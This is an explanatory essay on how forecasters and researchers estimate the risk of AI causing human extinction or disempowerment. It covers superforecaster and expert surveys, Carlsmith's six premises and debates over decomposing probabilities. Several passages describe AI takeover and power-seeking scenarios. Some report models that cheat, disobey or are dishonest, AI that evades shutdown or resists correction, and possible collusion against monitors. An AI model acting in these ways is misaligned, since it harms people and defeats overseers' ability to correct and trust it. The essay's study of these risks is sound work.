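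Critics also questioned whether the right people had taken part. Peter McCluskey, a participant, did not notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. The writer Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about extinction before, and that a few months of discussion alongside a dozen other questions was too little time to absorb them. If these criticisms were correct, a smaller group with better advocates and more time should have come closer to agreement.

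### The adversarial collaboration of 2023

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested that prediction through an adversarial collaboration in April and May 2023. In this method, opponents try to describe each other's views fairly and agree on what evidence would change their minds. The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the probability of extinction by AI below 1% in the tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. The researchers began their search for this group with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

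Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics read background material on AI risk, and most attended question-and-answer sessions with specialists. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side and tried to summarise that person's position.

The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The debate contributed little even to this small change. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them cited how governments and the public were responding to AI after the release of GPT-4. Because the researchers had picked people who disagreed, the size of the gap doesn't show how far apart experts and superforecasters usually are. The study is more useful for finding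 out what the disagreement consists of.

Misunderstanding does not seem to be the main cause of the disagreement. In a survey at the end, each side listed the other's best arguments, and the lists largely matched what the other side had written. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed one exception. Although the sceptics argued that extinction requires many things to go wrong, their list left out the concerned participants' first argument, that survival requires many things to go right, some of them unlikely.

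### How the gap depends on the outcome and the deadline

The researchers defined existential catastrophe narrowly, as extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. A future in which AI seized permanent control of a thriving economy and kept humans alive would not count. One concerned participant lowered their estimate because they had come to think such a takeover was more likely relative to the catastrophe in the question. The 20% is therefore probably too low for existential catastrophe in the usual sense, which includes permanent loss of control.

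The two sides came much closer when the researchers asked about less extreme outcomes and longer periods.

| Outcome from AI | Concerned | Sceptics | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 167 |
| More than 60% of humanity dies within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% | 32 |
| Extinction, a halving of the population, or very low wellbeing, by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 4.6 |
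| Any of those three outcomes within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 1.3 |

"Very low wellbeing" meant that people rated their lives below 4 out of 10 on average. Most of the convergence comes from including milder outcomes, not from changing the deadline. The sceptics gave a 4% chance that human misuse of AI would cause a large fall in wellbeing by 2100, twice the concerned group's estimate. They found it plausible that AI would make life much worse this century, but hardly plausible that it would end human life.

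Extending the deadline removes most of the remaining difference between the groups. The sceptics gave the three outcomes a 12% chance in the 22nd century and 20% in the eight centuries after that, while the concerned group gave 3% and 1%. The median forecast for when AI would displace humans as the main force deciding the future was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics.

Similar totals over a thousand years are weak evidence of agreement, because the two sides expected different disasters at different times and many participants stressed how little they trusted such distant forecasts. But the sceptics' 0.12% did not come from a belief that AI would stay weak. They gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant intellectual fields, and the concerned group gave 88%.

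### The questions that might settle the disagreement

Participants and researchers proposed about 250 possible cruxes, meaning events by 2030 that would change people's estimates of the risk by 2100. The researchers turned the best into forecasting questions and measured each one's value of information, which is how much a person should expect the answer to change their estimate. Suppose Alice puts the probability of catastrophe at 20% and sees a 35% chance that AI will learn to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If it does, she will raise her estimate to 28%, and otherwise she will lower it to 15.7%. The probability-weighted average of these is still 20%, but the question is informative because either answer would change her estimate.

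A similar measure, the value of discrimination, compares how much two people disagree now with how much they can expect to disagree once they know the answer. The table gives each group's median probability for some of the events, and the median effect on disagreement across all 121 pairings of a concerned participant with a sceptic.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned | Sceptics | Expected disagreement |
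|---|---|---|---|
| Independent testers find that AI can replicate, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 5.4% smaller |
| A robot assembles a detailed model car from written instructions | 20% | 5% | 2.8% smaller |
| Two major powers declare war and fight for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | 2.1% smaller |
| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 10% | 20% | 1.6% larger |
| Experts chosen by the concerned side agree on how AI could, in principle, be aligned | 5% | 5% | 2.0% larger |
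| Three of five named safety researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 3% | 10.3% larger |

The question about independent testers, such as the organisation METR, reduced disagreement in more pairs than any other question. In one typical pair, the concerned participant started at 22.9% and the sceptic at 0.2%. The concerned participant would rise to 30.5% if testers found the abilities in question and fall to 19.4% if they did not, while the sceptic would barely move. After weighting the two outcomes by how likely the pair thought they were, the researchers expected the gap to shrink only from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points.

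Updates are small partly because a person's estimate today should equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later. A sceptic at 0.1% can therefore expect at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 1%, since a larger chance would bring the average above 0.1%. The researchers also did not ask how people would react to several surprises at once, so nobody can add up the percentages to find how much of the gap all the questions would close together.

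Some answers would push the sides further apart. One question was whether several prominent safety researchers would halve their estimates. If they do not, which is the likelier outcome, the concerned group's estimates would rise and the sceptics' would stay the same. If they do, the concerned group's median would drop to 6%, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered would not change their estimates. Participants also disagreed about which events would be bad signs. Ten of the 22 thought that annual world economic growth above 15% by 2070 would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely, and four saw no effect. Some took such growth as evidence that people had learned to control powerful AI, and others as evidence that dangerous AI had arrived.

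Most of the questions run until 2030, but the one on economic growth runs until 2070. The question about mathematics is the most likely to have an answer already, since AI systems solved several famous open problems in 2026. The sceptics had considered a "yes" on this question twice as likely as the concerned group had, and that answer would leave the sceptics' median at 0.12% and the concerned group's at 20%. The question about independent testers could be answered "yes" early, but it can't be answered "no" until the end of 2030, and most of the expected narrowing of the gap between the groups would come from a "no".

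### Conditional trees

To find better questions, the institute's researchers also interviewed experts at length. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) spoke to 21 specialists in AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each interviewee gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named plausible events that would change it substantially, and then further events that would matter if the first ones happened. The result is a branching diagram with a probability of extinction at the end of each branch. The researchers turned the events into 75 precise questions, and eight skilled forecasters estimated how likely each event was and how it would change their view of the extinction risk.

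Researchers compared 13 questions drawn from interviews with ten of the most popular AI questions on public forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 were more informative than all ten platform questions. Among questions with a 2030 deadline, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the platforms.

The best question concerned AI causing large numbers of deaths while society failed to respond effectively. Averaged across the eight forecasters, learning its answer would provide 6.3% of the information that knowing the eventual outcome would. Another question, at 3.6%, concerned AI systems depriving people of basic rights, for example by freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for more than a year or keeping at least 5% of its voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. The best platform question, about whether researchers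 would succeed in aligning superintelligent AI, scored 0.28%.

These rankings depend heavily on who did the rating. All eight raters were skilled forecasters, relatively sceptical about AI risk, and they made many of their judgments quickly. They learned most from questions about concrete harm, while the experts put more weight on advanced abilities and whether AI was aligned. The experts in the study were all highly concerned, so McCaslin and colleagues could not separate the effect of expertise from the effect of already believing the risk to be high.

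### The standing panel in 2026

The institute's current project is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which began in June 2025 and will run until 2028. The panel's 339 experts make forecasts every month (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, 119 of them work on AI policy, 76 are computer scientists, 76 work in the AI industry and 68 are economists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public also take part.

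In the panel's ninth wave of questions, in May and June 2026, the median expert put the probability of a global catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 was slow and at 10% if it was rapid. Even the higher figure is below the 12% that the tournament's AI experts gave in 2022 without assuming rapid progress. The difference probably comes more from the choice of experts than from any growth in confidence, since the tournament relied on 30 people and the panel draws on several professions.

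If two people accept the conditional figures and disagree only about the speed of AI progress, both their overall estimates should lie between 2% and 10%. Disagreement about the next few years of progress can therefore account for at most a fivefold difference, far less than the 167-fold gap of 2023.

Even with rapid progress, the median expert thought a catastrophe on this scale unlikely this century. In written explanations, forecasters on both sides agreed that faster progress would leave society less time to adapt. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that they disagreed about how likely a disaster was to reach the 10% threshold, and that some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first. The figures do not measure the effect of deliberately speeding AI up, because a world with rapid progress might also have weaker rules or fiercer competition between countries,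 and forecasters would take that into account.

The experts also estimated the chance of a catastrophe from any cause. With rapid progress, the median was 15% by 2100, and the median expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI. With slow progress, AI's share was about 30%. Some forecasters found it hard to imagine a future catastrophe in which AI played no part, so AI's share may depend partly on how forecasters classify cases such as a terrorist using an AI system to design a pathogen.

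Superforecasters gave the much smaller AI-driven harm event, with its threshold of 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, a 70% chance by 2050, so they do not dismiss harm from AI in general. Experts gave it 62% and the public 35%. Both superforecasters and experts thought that if such an event did occur, there was a one-in-four chance of it happening by 2031, which implies a probability of roughly 15% by that date for the experts. Forecasters most often expected it to involve cyberattacks or errors that AI had introduced into critical infrastructure.

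### A vote share reported as a probability

An earlier result from the panel needed correcting. In November 2025 the institute reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) pointed out that panellists had instead predicted what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid" over "slow" or "moderate" as the best description of AI progress. The 23% was therefore an expected share of the vote, not the chance that "rapid" would win. A candidate expected to get 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning.

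The share of the panel that a panellist predicts will choose "rapid" can be higher or lower than her own probability of rapid progress. Suppose she thinks rapid progress is 5% likely, and expects 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% if it does not. She should then predict a share of 0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 10% = 13.5%, nearly three times her own probability. If she were almost certain of rapid progress, she would predict a share close to 80%, well below her own probability.

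After this critic and a blogger called titotal raised the problem, the Forecasting Research Institute changed the sentence to state that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will say the world most closely matches the rapid scenario. Nobody can recover the experts' probabilities from these answers, so the 23% cannot be used to weight the panel's conditional forecasts. The critic also complained that even the slow scenario described very fast progress, which left people who expected less without a suitable option.

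### Why experts and superforecasters disagree

Superforecasters may know less about AI than experts, but that doesn't seem to fully explain why the two groups disagree about extinction. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached that standard in 2025. But the two groups often agreed about near-term AI developments and still disagreed about extinction. By spring 2026, even their long-range expectations of AI ability were close. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), both groups put the chance of artificial general intelligence before 2100 at 80%. If it does arrive, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

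The 2023 adversarial collaboration also makes it unlikely that unfamiliarity with the arguments explains most of the gap. Field found that less worried researchers were less familiar with safety concepts, which left open whether learning the concepts would change their minds. The sceptics in the 2023 study spent a median of 80 hours on the subject and moved their forecasts by 0.02 percentage points. There were only 11 sceptics and no comparison group, so the study cannot rule out that deeper engagement would persuade other people.

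Differences in who took part explain more. About 42% of the tournament's experts, but only 9% of its superforecasters, had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement suggested that joining such a tournament was a stranger choice for a working scientist than for a hobbyist forecaster. The experts who joined may therefore have been unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including the idea that AI could end the world. This is a guess, because nobody gave the participants personality tests.

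The tournament's experts put the probability of extinction through nuclear war by 2100 at 0.55%, more than seven times the superforecasters' 0.074%. The ratio is almost the same for AI, though the gap in percentage points is much larger. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and biological threats. Knowledge of AI cannot explain why experts were so much more worried about nuclear extinction, so at least part of the gap on AI seems to reflect a general difference in how likely people consider extreme disasters.

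That tendency may come from different starting assumptions. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the sceptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants began from what happened to other species after humans arrived, when large mammals died out on most continents. Each side then asked the other for strong reasons to abandon its own starting point. The choice of starting point can greatly change the estimate. If catastrophe requires six independent steps, each with a 50% chance, its probability is under 2%. If survival requires six independent safeguards to work, each 90% reliable, the probability of catastrophe is 47%.

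The sceptics also gave less weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. A commenter on the study argued that the concerned side must use such arguments because, unlike the sceptics, it is predicting a break with history. Another replied that long arguments about the future usually turn out to be wrong, whatever the reason for making them, and that failure to persuade a group of proven forecasters counts against an argument. This reply has some force, but it assumes that the forecasters' skill extends to unprecedented events. Most of the evidence for that skill comes from questions about politics and economics with deadlines of up to two years.

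The groups also disagreed about how society would react. Sceptics expected people to notice danger early and put adequate safeguards in place. They gave a 20% chance that humanity would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, because of cost, a collective decision or some other reason. The concerned group put this chance at 4% and argued that competition would push developers to be careless.

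The concerned group gave an 80% chance that by 2030 the United States would require AI systems to be tested before deployment, while the sceptics gave 10%. Such a rule would not have changed either group's median estimate of catastrophe, so their disagreement was not simply about regulation. The sceptics seem to have been confident because they expected people to respond to visible danger, while the concerned group doubted that the response would be strong enough or come in time. If so, a serious but contained AI disaster would be much more informative than a new law, because people could see how well society responded.

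### Samotsvety

Not all skilled forecasters give low estimates. In 2022, Samotsvety, a small group with an excellent record in forecasting competitions, published its members' combined forecasts on AI. The group estimated a 25% chance that misaligned AI would take over by 2100, assuming that no other catastrophe prevented the development of advanced AI first. It also estimated an 81% chance of transformative AI by 2100, under a similar assumption, and a 32% chance of artificial general intelligence within 20 years.

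A takeover might not kill everyone, so Samotsvety's 25% is not directly comparable with the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction. If a quarter of takeovers ended in extinction, as Greenblatt guesses, Samotsvety's figure would imply about a 6% chance of extinction. That is still 16 times the superforecasters' median and twice the median of the tournament's AI experts.

Samotsvety also did well in Scott Alexander's forecasting contests two years in a row. Another commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement pointed out that the forecasting platform Metaculus and the forecaster Peter Wildeford had strong results in the same contests, and that all three gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The commenter warned that three is a very small sample and that the forecasters' social circles may have influenced their views. Samotsvety built its record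 on short-range questions, as did the superforecasters who give much lower figures.

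## Estimates built up step by step from a chain of events

If one forecaster puts the risk at 25% and another at 0.4%, the totals don't reveal where their reasoning diverges. Decomposition makes this easier to find. The forecaster breaks the catastrophe into steps, estimates how likely each step is if all the earlier ones have happened, and multiplies the results:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

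The conditions can change the answer a lot. Suppose 10% of burglars can pick a certain lock and 10% can disable a certain alarm. Multiplying those figures gives a 1% chance that a burglar can get past both. But if 60% of the burglars who can pick the lock can also disable the alarm, the right answer is 10% × 60% = 6%.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith made the best-known estimate of this kind in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), while working at Open Philanthropy. He estimated how likely humanity is to permanently lose power by 2070 to AI systems it can't control. His argument concerns what he calls APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware), which outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and they model the world well enough to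 represent the effects of gaining power over people.

| Premise, assuming all the earlier ones | Credence | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
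| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, causing over $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith doubted premise 2 mainly because collections of specialised tools might handle most of the tasks that seem to need a planning agent. On premise 3, he observed that developers select AI systems for how they behave and don't directly control or understand the objectives that result. He went no higher than 40% partly because testing might expose many problems before deployment, and partly because researchers might have 50 years to solve them. The damage in premise 4 equals that of about six Hurricane Katrinas, and he expected smaller incidents to serve as warnings first. Premise 5 is true only if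 people fail to contain the problem even after that much damage.

He considers the result a lower bound even for catastrophes caused by power-seeking AI, because some could happen without all six premises being true. Someone might, for instance, build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. He suggested adding a percentage point or two for such cases. The estimate excludes catastrophes in which people misuse AI.

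By May 2022 Carlsmith's estimate had risen above 10%. The note he added to the report gives no new figures for the premises, so readers can't tell which ones changed. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (November 2025), he announced that he was joining Anthropic to help design the character of its Claude models. He still put the chance that advanced AI destroys or disempowers humanity in double digits.

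### How small changes add up

Because the probabilities of the steps are multiplied together, raising any one of them by a quarter raises the total by a quarter. A change of ten percentage points therefore changes the total most when the original figure is low. Raising premise 3 or premise 5 from 40% to 50% takes the total from 5.1% to 6.4%, while raising premise 2 from 80% to 90% takes it to 5.8%. Someone ten points more pessimistic than Carlsmith about every premise, with the last capped at 100%, would arrive at 12.7%, and someone ten points more optimistic would arrive at 1.6%.

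Carlsmith's own low and high figures gave overall probabilities from about 1% to about 40%. Even his central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and which considerations he was thinking about. He also experimented with drawing each factor at random from a range, an approach the writer Froolow later developed using other people's answers.

### Reviewers and superforecasters

Twelve people, including philosophers, AI researchers and forecasters, reviewed the report and gave their own estimates, which ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%, with a median just under 3%. The last column of the table leaves out one reviewer who regrouped the premises and another whose answers were ambiguous. The forecasting company Good Judgment also asked a group of superforecasters about the premises. Carlsmith published the superforecasters' final answers, from May 2023, in *Superforecasting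 the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Range among ten reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems feasible by 2070 | 65% | 80% | 10% to 90% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 90% | 20% to 90% |
| 3. Alignment much harder | 40% | 58% | 0.1% to 80% |
| 4. Trillion-dollar damage | 65% | 25% | 10% to 95% |
| 5. Permanent disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 0.5% to 95% |
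| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 50% to 98% |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises, which together come to 42% on their figures and 21% on his. But they were far more optimistic about what would happen next. If those premises hold, their figures imply about a 1% chance of permanent disempowerment, compared with 26% on his. Similarly, both sides in the adversarial collaboration of 2023 expected powerful AI but disagreed about whether people would contain the danger.

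The philosopher David Thorstad gave the lowest estimate of the 12, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, gave one of the highest. They gave similar probabilities that APS systems would be feasible, 75% and 77%. But Thorstad gave premise 3 a 0.1% chance and premise 5 a 0.5% chance, while Kokotajlo gave them 75% and 95%. The products of their six answers differ by a factor of about two million, and those two premises account for a factor of about 140,000.

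When asked directly, the superforecasters put the chance of all six premises being true at 1%, but their median answers for the individual premises multiply to only 0.2%. Using medians may explain part of this gap. Suppose three forecasters give two premises probabilities of 80% and 5%, 5% and 80%, and 5% and 5%. The median for each premise is 5%, and these medians multiply to 0.25%. But two of the three forecasters would get 4% by multiplying their own answers.

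The superforecasters also put the chance of artificial general intelligence by 2070 at 40%, and the chance of it then causing an existential catastrophe by 2200 at 6%. Together, these estimates imply a risk of at least 2.4% by 2200. Carlsmith did not move far towards the superforecasters' figures, because their written arguments had not persuaded him and he considered premise 6 largely a question of ethics. But the results made him somewhat more sceptical of his own reasoning.

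### What has happened since 2021

AI progress bears most directly on the first two premises. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), by a researcher at OpenAI and Harvard, describes an OpenAI model that refuted an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry. A summary of the model's reasoning ran to 125 pages, which the researcher takes as clear evidence that the model can form and carry out long-term plans. With more than 40 years left before Carlsmith's deadline, 65% now looks much too low for premise 1, though it is debatable whether any current system meets all of his conditions. Competition among AI companies to sell agents makes 80% look low for premise 2 as well. Setting both to 100% and keeping the other premises unchanged would raise the overall estimate to 9.9%.

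The later premises should probably change too. Carlsmith's 40% for premise 3 relied partly on researchers having 50 years to work on the problem, which is a weaker reason if APS systems arrive within ten. The OpenAI researcher offers evidence in the other direction. Current models are sometimes dishonest, disobey instructions and cheat, but usually in ways related to the task. A model might satisfy the letter of a request, or break an obvious rule to finish, but it rarely pretends to do one thing while pursuing an unrelated goal. If this "bounded misalignment" continues, developers can use AI systems to monitor one another without fearing that they will collude. The researcher concedes that more capable systems may start to scheme, and that detecting this will become harder.

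Premises 4 and 5 remain largely untested. No AI system has yet caused a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, but Carlsmith and his most optimistic reviewers would all have expected no such damage by now. Premise 6 is a judgment about the value of a future without human control, and events so far can't settle it.

### The multiple stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author with Nate Soares of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), thinks nobody should estimate probabilities by multiplying stages. *Multiple stage fallacy* illustrates his objection with an August 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination and gave him at most a 50% chance at each, and so at most a 2% chance overall. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four stages. Silver's figures for the last two implied at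 most a 25% chance, but prediction markets gave Trump 75%.

Silver's 2% forecast in August may have been reasonable even though Trump went on to win. He more likely went wrong in estimating the later stages. If Trump got through the first four, he was probably a much stronger candidate than Silver had assumed, so the last two should have looked easier. People find it hard to change their views this much in response to a success they are only imagining.

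Yudkowsky adds that people prefer moderate probabilities, so a forecaster can push the estimate for almost any outcome towards zero by listing enough stages. If the probability of each of six stages should be 95%, the combined probability is 74%, but a forecaster who cautiously gives each stage 80% will get 26%. Forecasters may also treat optional stages as necessary. For example, Silver's last stage was a contest at the party convention, but Trump won enough delegates to avoid one.

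Carlsmith discussed these problems in his report and tried a version with three premises instead of six. It gave 65% × 35% × 20%, again about 5%. This is a weak check, because he already had the first answer in mind and had tried to keep his figures consistent. He also warned that using very few premises can hide necessary steps. Kokotajlo's answers are more suggestive, because his six figures multiply to 44% but he put the overall risk at 65%. The difference could come from the bias Yudkowsky describes or from routes to catastrophe that the six premises leave out.

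Jeff Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* defends the method. He had used it to estimate how likely cryonics, freezing dead people in the hope of reviving them, was to work. He wanted it to work, and before building his model he decided what probability would persuade him to sign up. He argues that people estimating something large and uncertain have little to go on, and that thinking through the steps helps them avoid the planning fallacy, the tendency to expect things to go more smoothly than they do.

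Multiplying the probabilities is sound if each one is conditional on the earlier steps, so the dispute is about how well people estimate them. If every estimate is 10% too low, a chain of six steps gives 53% of the correct probability, and a chain of 12 gives only 28%. One failed election forecast can't show how large the error usually is.

### More than one route to catastrophe

Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the highest estimate among Carlsmith's reviewers. His *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* calls Carlsmith's 5% much too low. *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (Soares, 2022) argues that survival is the outcome that needs many things to go right. Researchers must foresee every lethal problem in time to solve it. A leading developer must have long enough to make its system safe, and must be able to tell real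 solutions from false ones. Soares calls ruin "disjunctive" because failure at any of several points would be enough to cause it, and he puts the risk above 90%.

Soares accepts that these requirements are correlated, because a society competent enough to meet one would probably meet others. The chance of survival is therefore higher than the product of the separate chances. But he doubts that humanity is that competent, citing the American government's response to COVID-19. His estimate depends more on this judgment than on the number of requirements he lists. The blogger titotal objected that Soares had left out a crucial premise, that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity. Rob Bensinger, who had helped edit the essay, replied that human scientific ability is a by-product of evolution and that machines could far exceed it.

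In *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Eli Lifland, another of Carlsmith's reviewers, suspects that Carlsmith's framing lowers people's estimates because it asks whether humanity avoids a catastrophe rather than whether it reaches a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. A world that escapes disaster with one AI system may face the same danger from another developer's system a year later.

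*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes the opposite error, in which slightly overestimating the probability of each of many routes can produce a very large total. Ten mutually exclusive routes that deserve 1% each add up to 10%. If a forecaster gives each of them 4%, which still sounds modest, the total is 40%. People who call the case for catastrophe disjunctive rarely write down a figure for each route, so nobody can check for this error.

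### Combining routes that depend on one another

Simple addition works only if no two routes can both happen. For any two routes, the formula is

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

and for several independent routes it is

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Routes can also share their early steps. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives this formula for two that do:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

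p₁ is the probability of transformative AI, p₂ the probability that it then takes over, p₃ the probability that the AI in control is misaligned, and p₄ the probability that an aligned one still resists correction. If these are 80%, 30%, 40% and 10%, the misaligned case contributes 9.6% and the aligned case 1.4%, for a total of 11%. The two can be added because the AI in control can't be both aligned and misaligned.

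More often, routes are related because the same conditions make several of them more likely. Suppose three routes to catastrophe each have a 10% chance of happening. If they are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 27%. Now suppose there is a 25% chance that the world handles AI carelessly, which gives each route a 34% chance, and a 75% chance that it handles AI carefully, which gives each route a 2% chance. Each route still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance that at least one happens falls to 22%, because the catastrophes tend to occur together, when AI is handled carelessly.

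Dependence has the opposite effect if a catastrophe requires all three events. Treating them as independent would give a probability of 0.1%, but the shared cause raises it to about 1%. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) explains that safety measures pose the same problem. If ten independent safeguards each had a 10% chance of failing, all ten would fail once in ten billion cases. A 1% chance of a flaw that defeats all ten would make total failure 100 million times more likely.

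### Checking that no route is missing

Even a forecaster who combines the routes correctly can overlook some. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* describes a model intended to cover every kind of catastrophe involving artificial general intelligence. Assuming that such AI exists by 2070, the model's estimate of the risk of an existential catastrophe is about 12%. Loss of control accounts for only half of that risk, so a chain like Carlsmith's would miss the other half.

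Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, provide a checklist of ways that omnicide, the killing of all or almost all humans, could happen. They classify these by who intends the killing: nobody, a state, an institution such as a company, an individual or small group, or an AI. In their example where nobody intends it, machines come to dominate the economy, solar panels replace farmland because they are more profitable, and most people starve. In their example involving states, automated drone fleets retaliate against each other until the conflict becomes a world war.

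Every possible omnicide fits at least one of the five categories. A forecaster who assigns each scenario only to the first category it fits can estimate the probability of each category and add the probabilities without counting any scenario twice. Carlsmith's chain mostly concerns the last category, so someone who started from it would also have to estimate how much the other four add to the total probability.

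The checklist can't show whether the forecaster has thought of every scenario within a category, and sorting the scenarios takes judgment. In the starvation example, for instance, machines also kill human protesters "as pests", though this is not what kills most people. Critch and Tsimerman also leave out extinction through falling birth rates. And because they consider only killing, the list omits a future in which people survive but are permanently disempowered, although that would be an existential catastrophe.

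Some futures are hard to describe as a sequence of steps. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* guesses that if advanced AI turns out badly, the most likely explanation will be a "hot mess" of many factors with no single cause. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) discusses a technique suited to such cases, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, which examines how danger can build up through variations in ordinary practice without any particular control failing. The method helps people notice gradual problems, but it doesn't produce a probability.

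### Probabilistic risk assessment, from reactors to AI

Engineers in other industries have long estimated the risk of disasters that are too rare to estimate from past cases. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, which *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes as the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the probability of catastrophic failure in a complex system. An event tree starts with a mishap and branches according to whether each safeguard works. A fault tree starts with a failure and traces the combinations of smaller faults that could cause it.

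Suppose a nuclear power station loses its outside electricity once every ten years. Its backup generators fail on 1% of those occasions, and emergency cooling then fails 2% of the time. The event tree gives 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.00002 meltdowns a year, or one every 50,000 years. A fault tree can show where the 1% comes from. If each of two generators independently fails 5% of the time, both will fail 0.25% of the time. Contaminated fuel in a tank they share might add another 0.75%, three times the contribution from independent failures.

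Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, explain why the method doesn't carry over directly to AI. Engineers can divide a power grid into generators, lines and transformers and combine their known failure rates, but nobody can divide a neural network into parts this way. An AI system may also find ways to fail that its designers never considered. They write that, to a traditional risk assessor, an AI system resembles a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

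Their adaptation therefore starts from a structured list of an AI system's capabilities, knowledge, means of acting and areas of impact. Assessors trace how each item could lead to harm, and work backwards from possible harms to the features that would enable them. They record their assumptions and place the likelihood and severity of each risk in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude.

Giving a range for each step avoids false precision, but the ranges widen quickly when multiplied. If we know only that each of three steps has a probability between 1% and 10%, the combined probability could be anywhere from one in a million to one in a thousand.

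Other projects map the structure of the argument before trying to assign probabilities. The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR), which published a summary report in 2022, drew the main hypotheses and disagreements about advanced AI as a connected diagram. The accompanying software could also take probability estimates. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) traces pathways for six kinds of catastrophe, including sudden and gradual loss of control, but does not assign them probabilities.

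A Bayesian network turns this kind of map into a calculation. It gives each factor a probability that depends on the factors leading into it, and forecasters can update the whole network when new evidence arrives. These networks can become complex, because a factor with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 separate probabilities, one for each combination of causes. Standard networks also can't represent feedback loops, such as an attack that prompts better defences, which then change later attacks.

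### What is measured and what is judgment

Jackson and colleagues drew on a workshop of 22 experts to list the unsolved problems in modelling catastrophic AI risks. One is that a model's inputs may be correlated. Most current models assume independence, although an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at evading detection. Modelling every correlation would require estimates of still more unknown quantities, since a model with five inputs has ten pairs that might be correlated, and one with ten inputs has 45.

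Another problem is that a model can include only some of the possible scenarios. The workshop's participants therefore suggested that many current estimates may be lower bounds, but this holds only if the figures for the included scenarios aren't too high. Most models also describe a single moment, although attackers and defenders constantly adapt. The models are also hard to test because the catastrophes they describe have not happened. The participants favoured building several models on different assumptions. Even if the totals differ, the same precaution may reduce the risk most in every model, which could be enough for some decisions.

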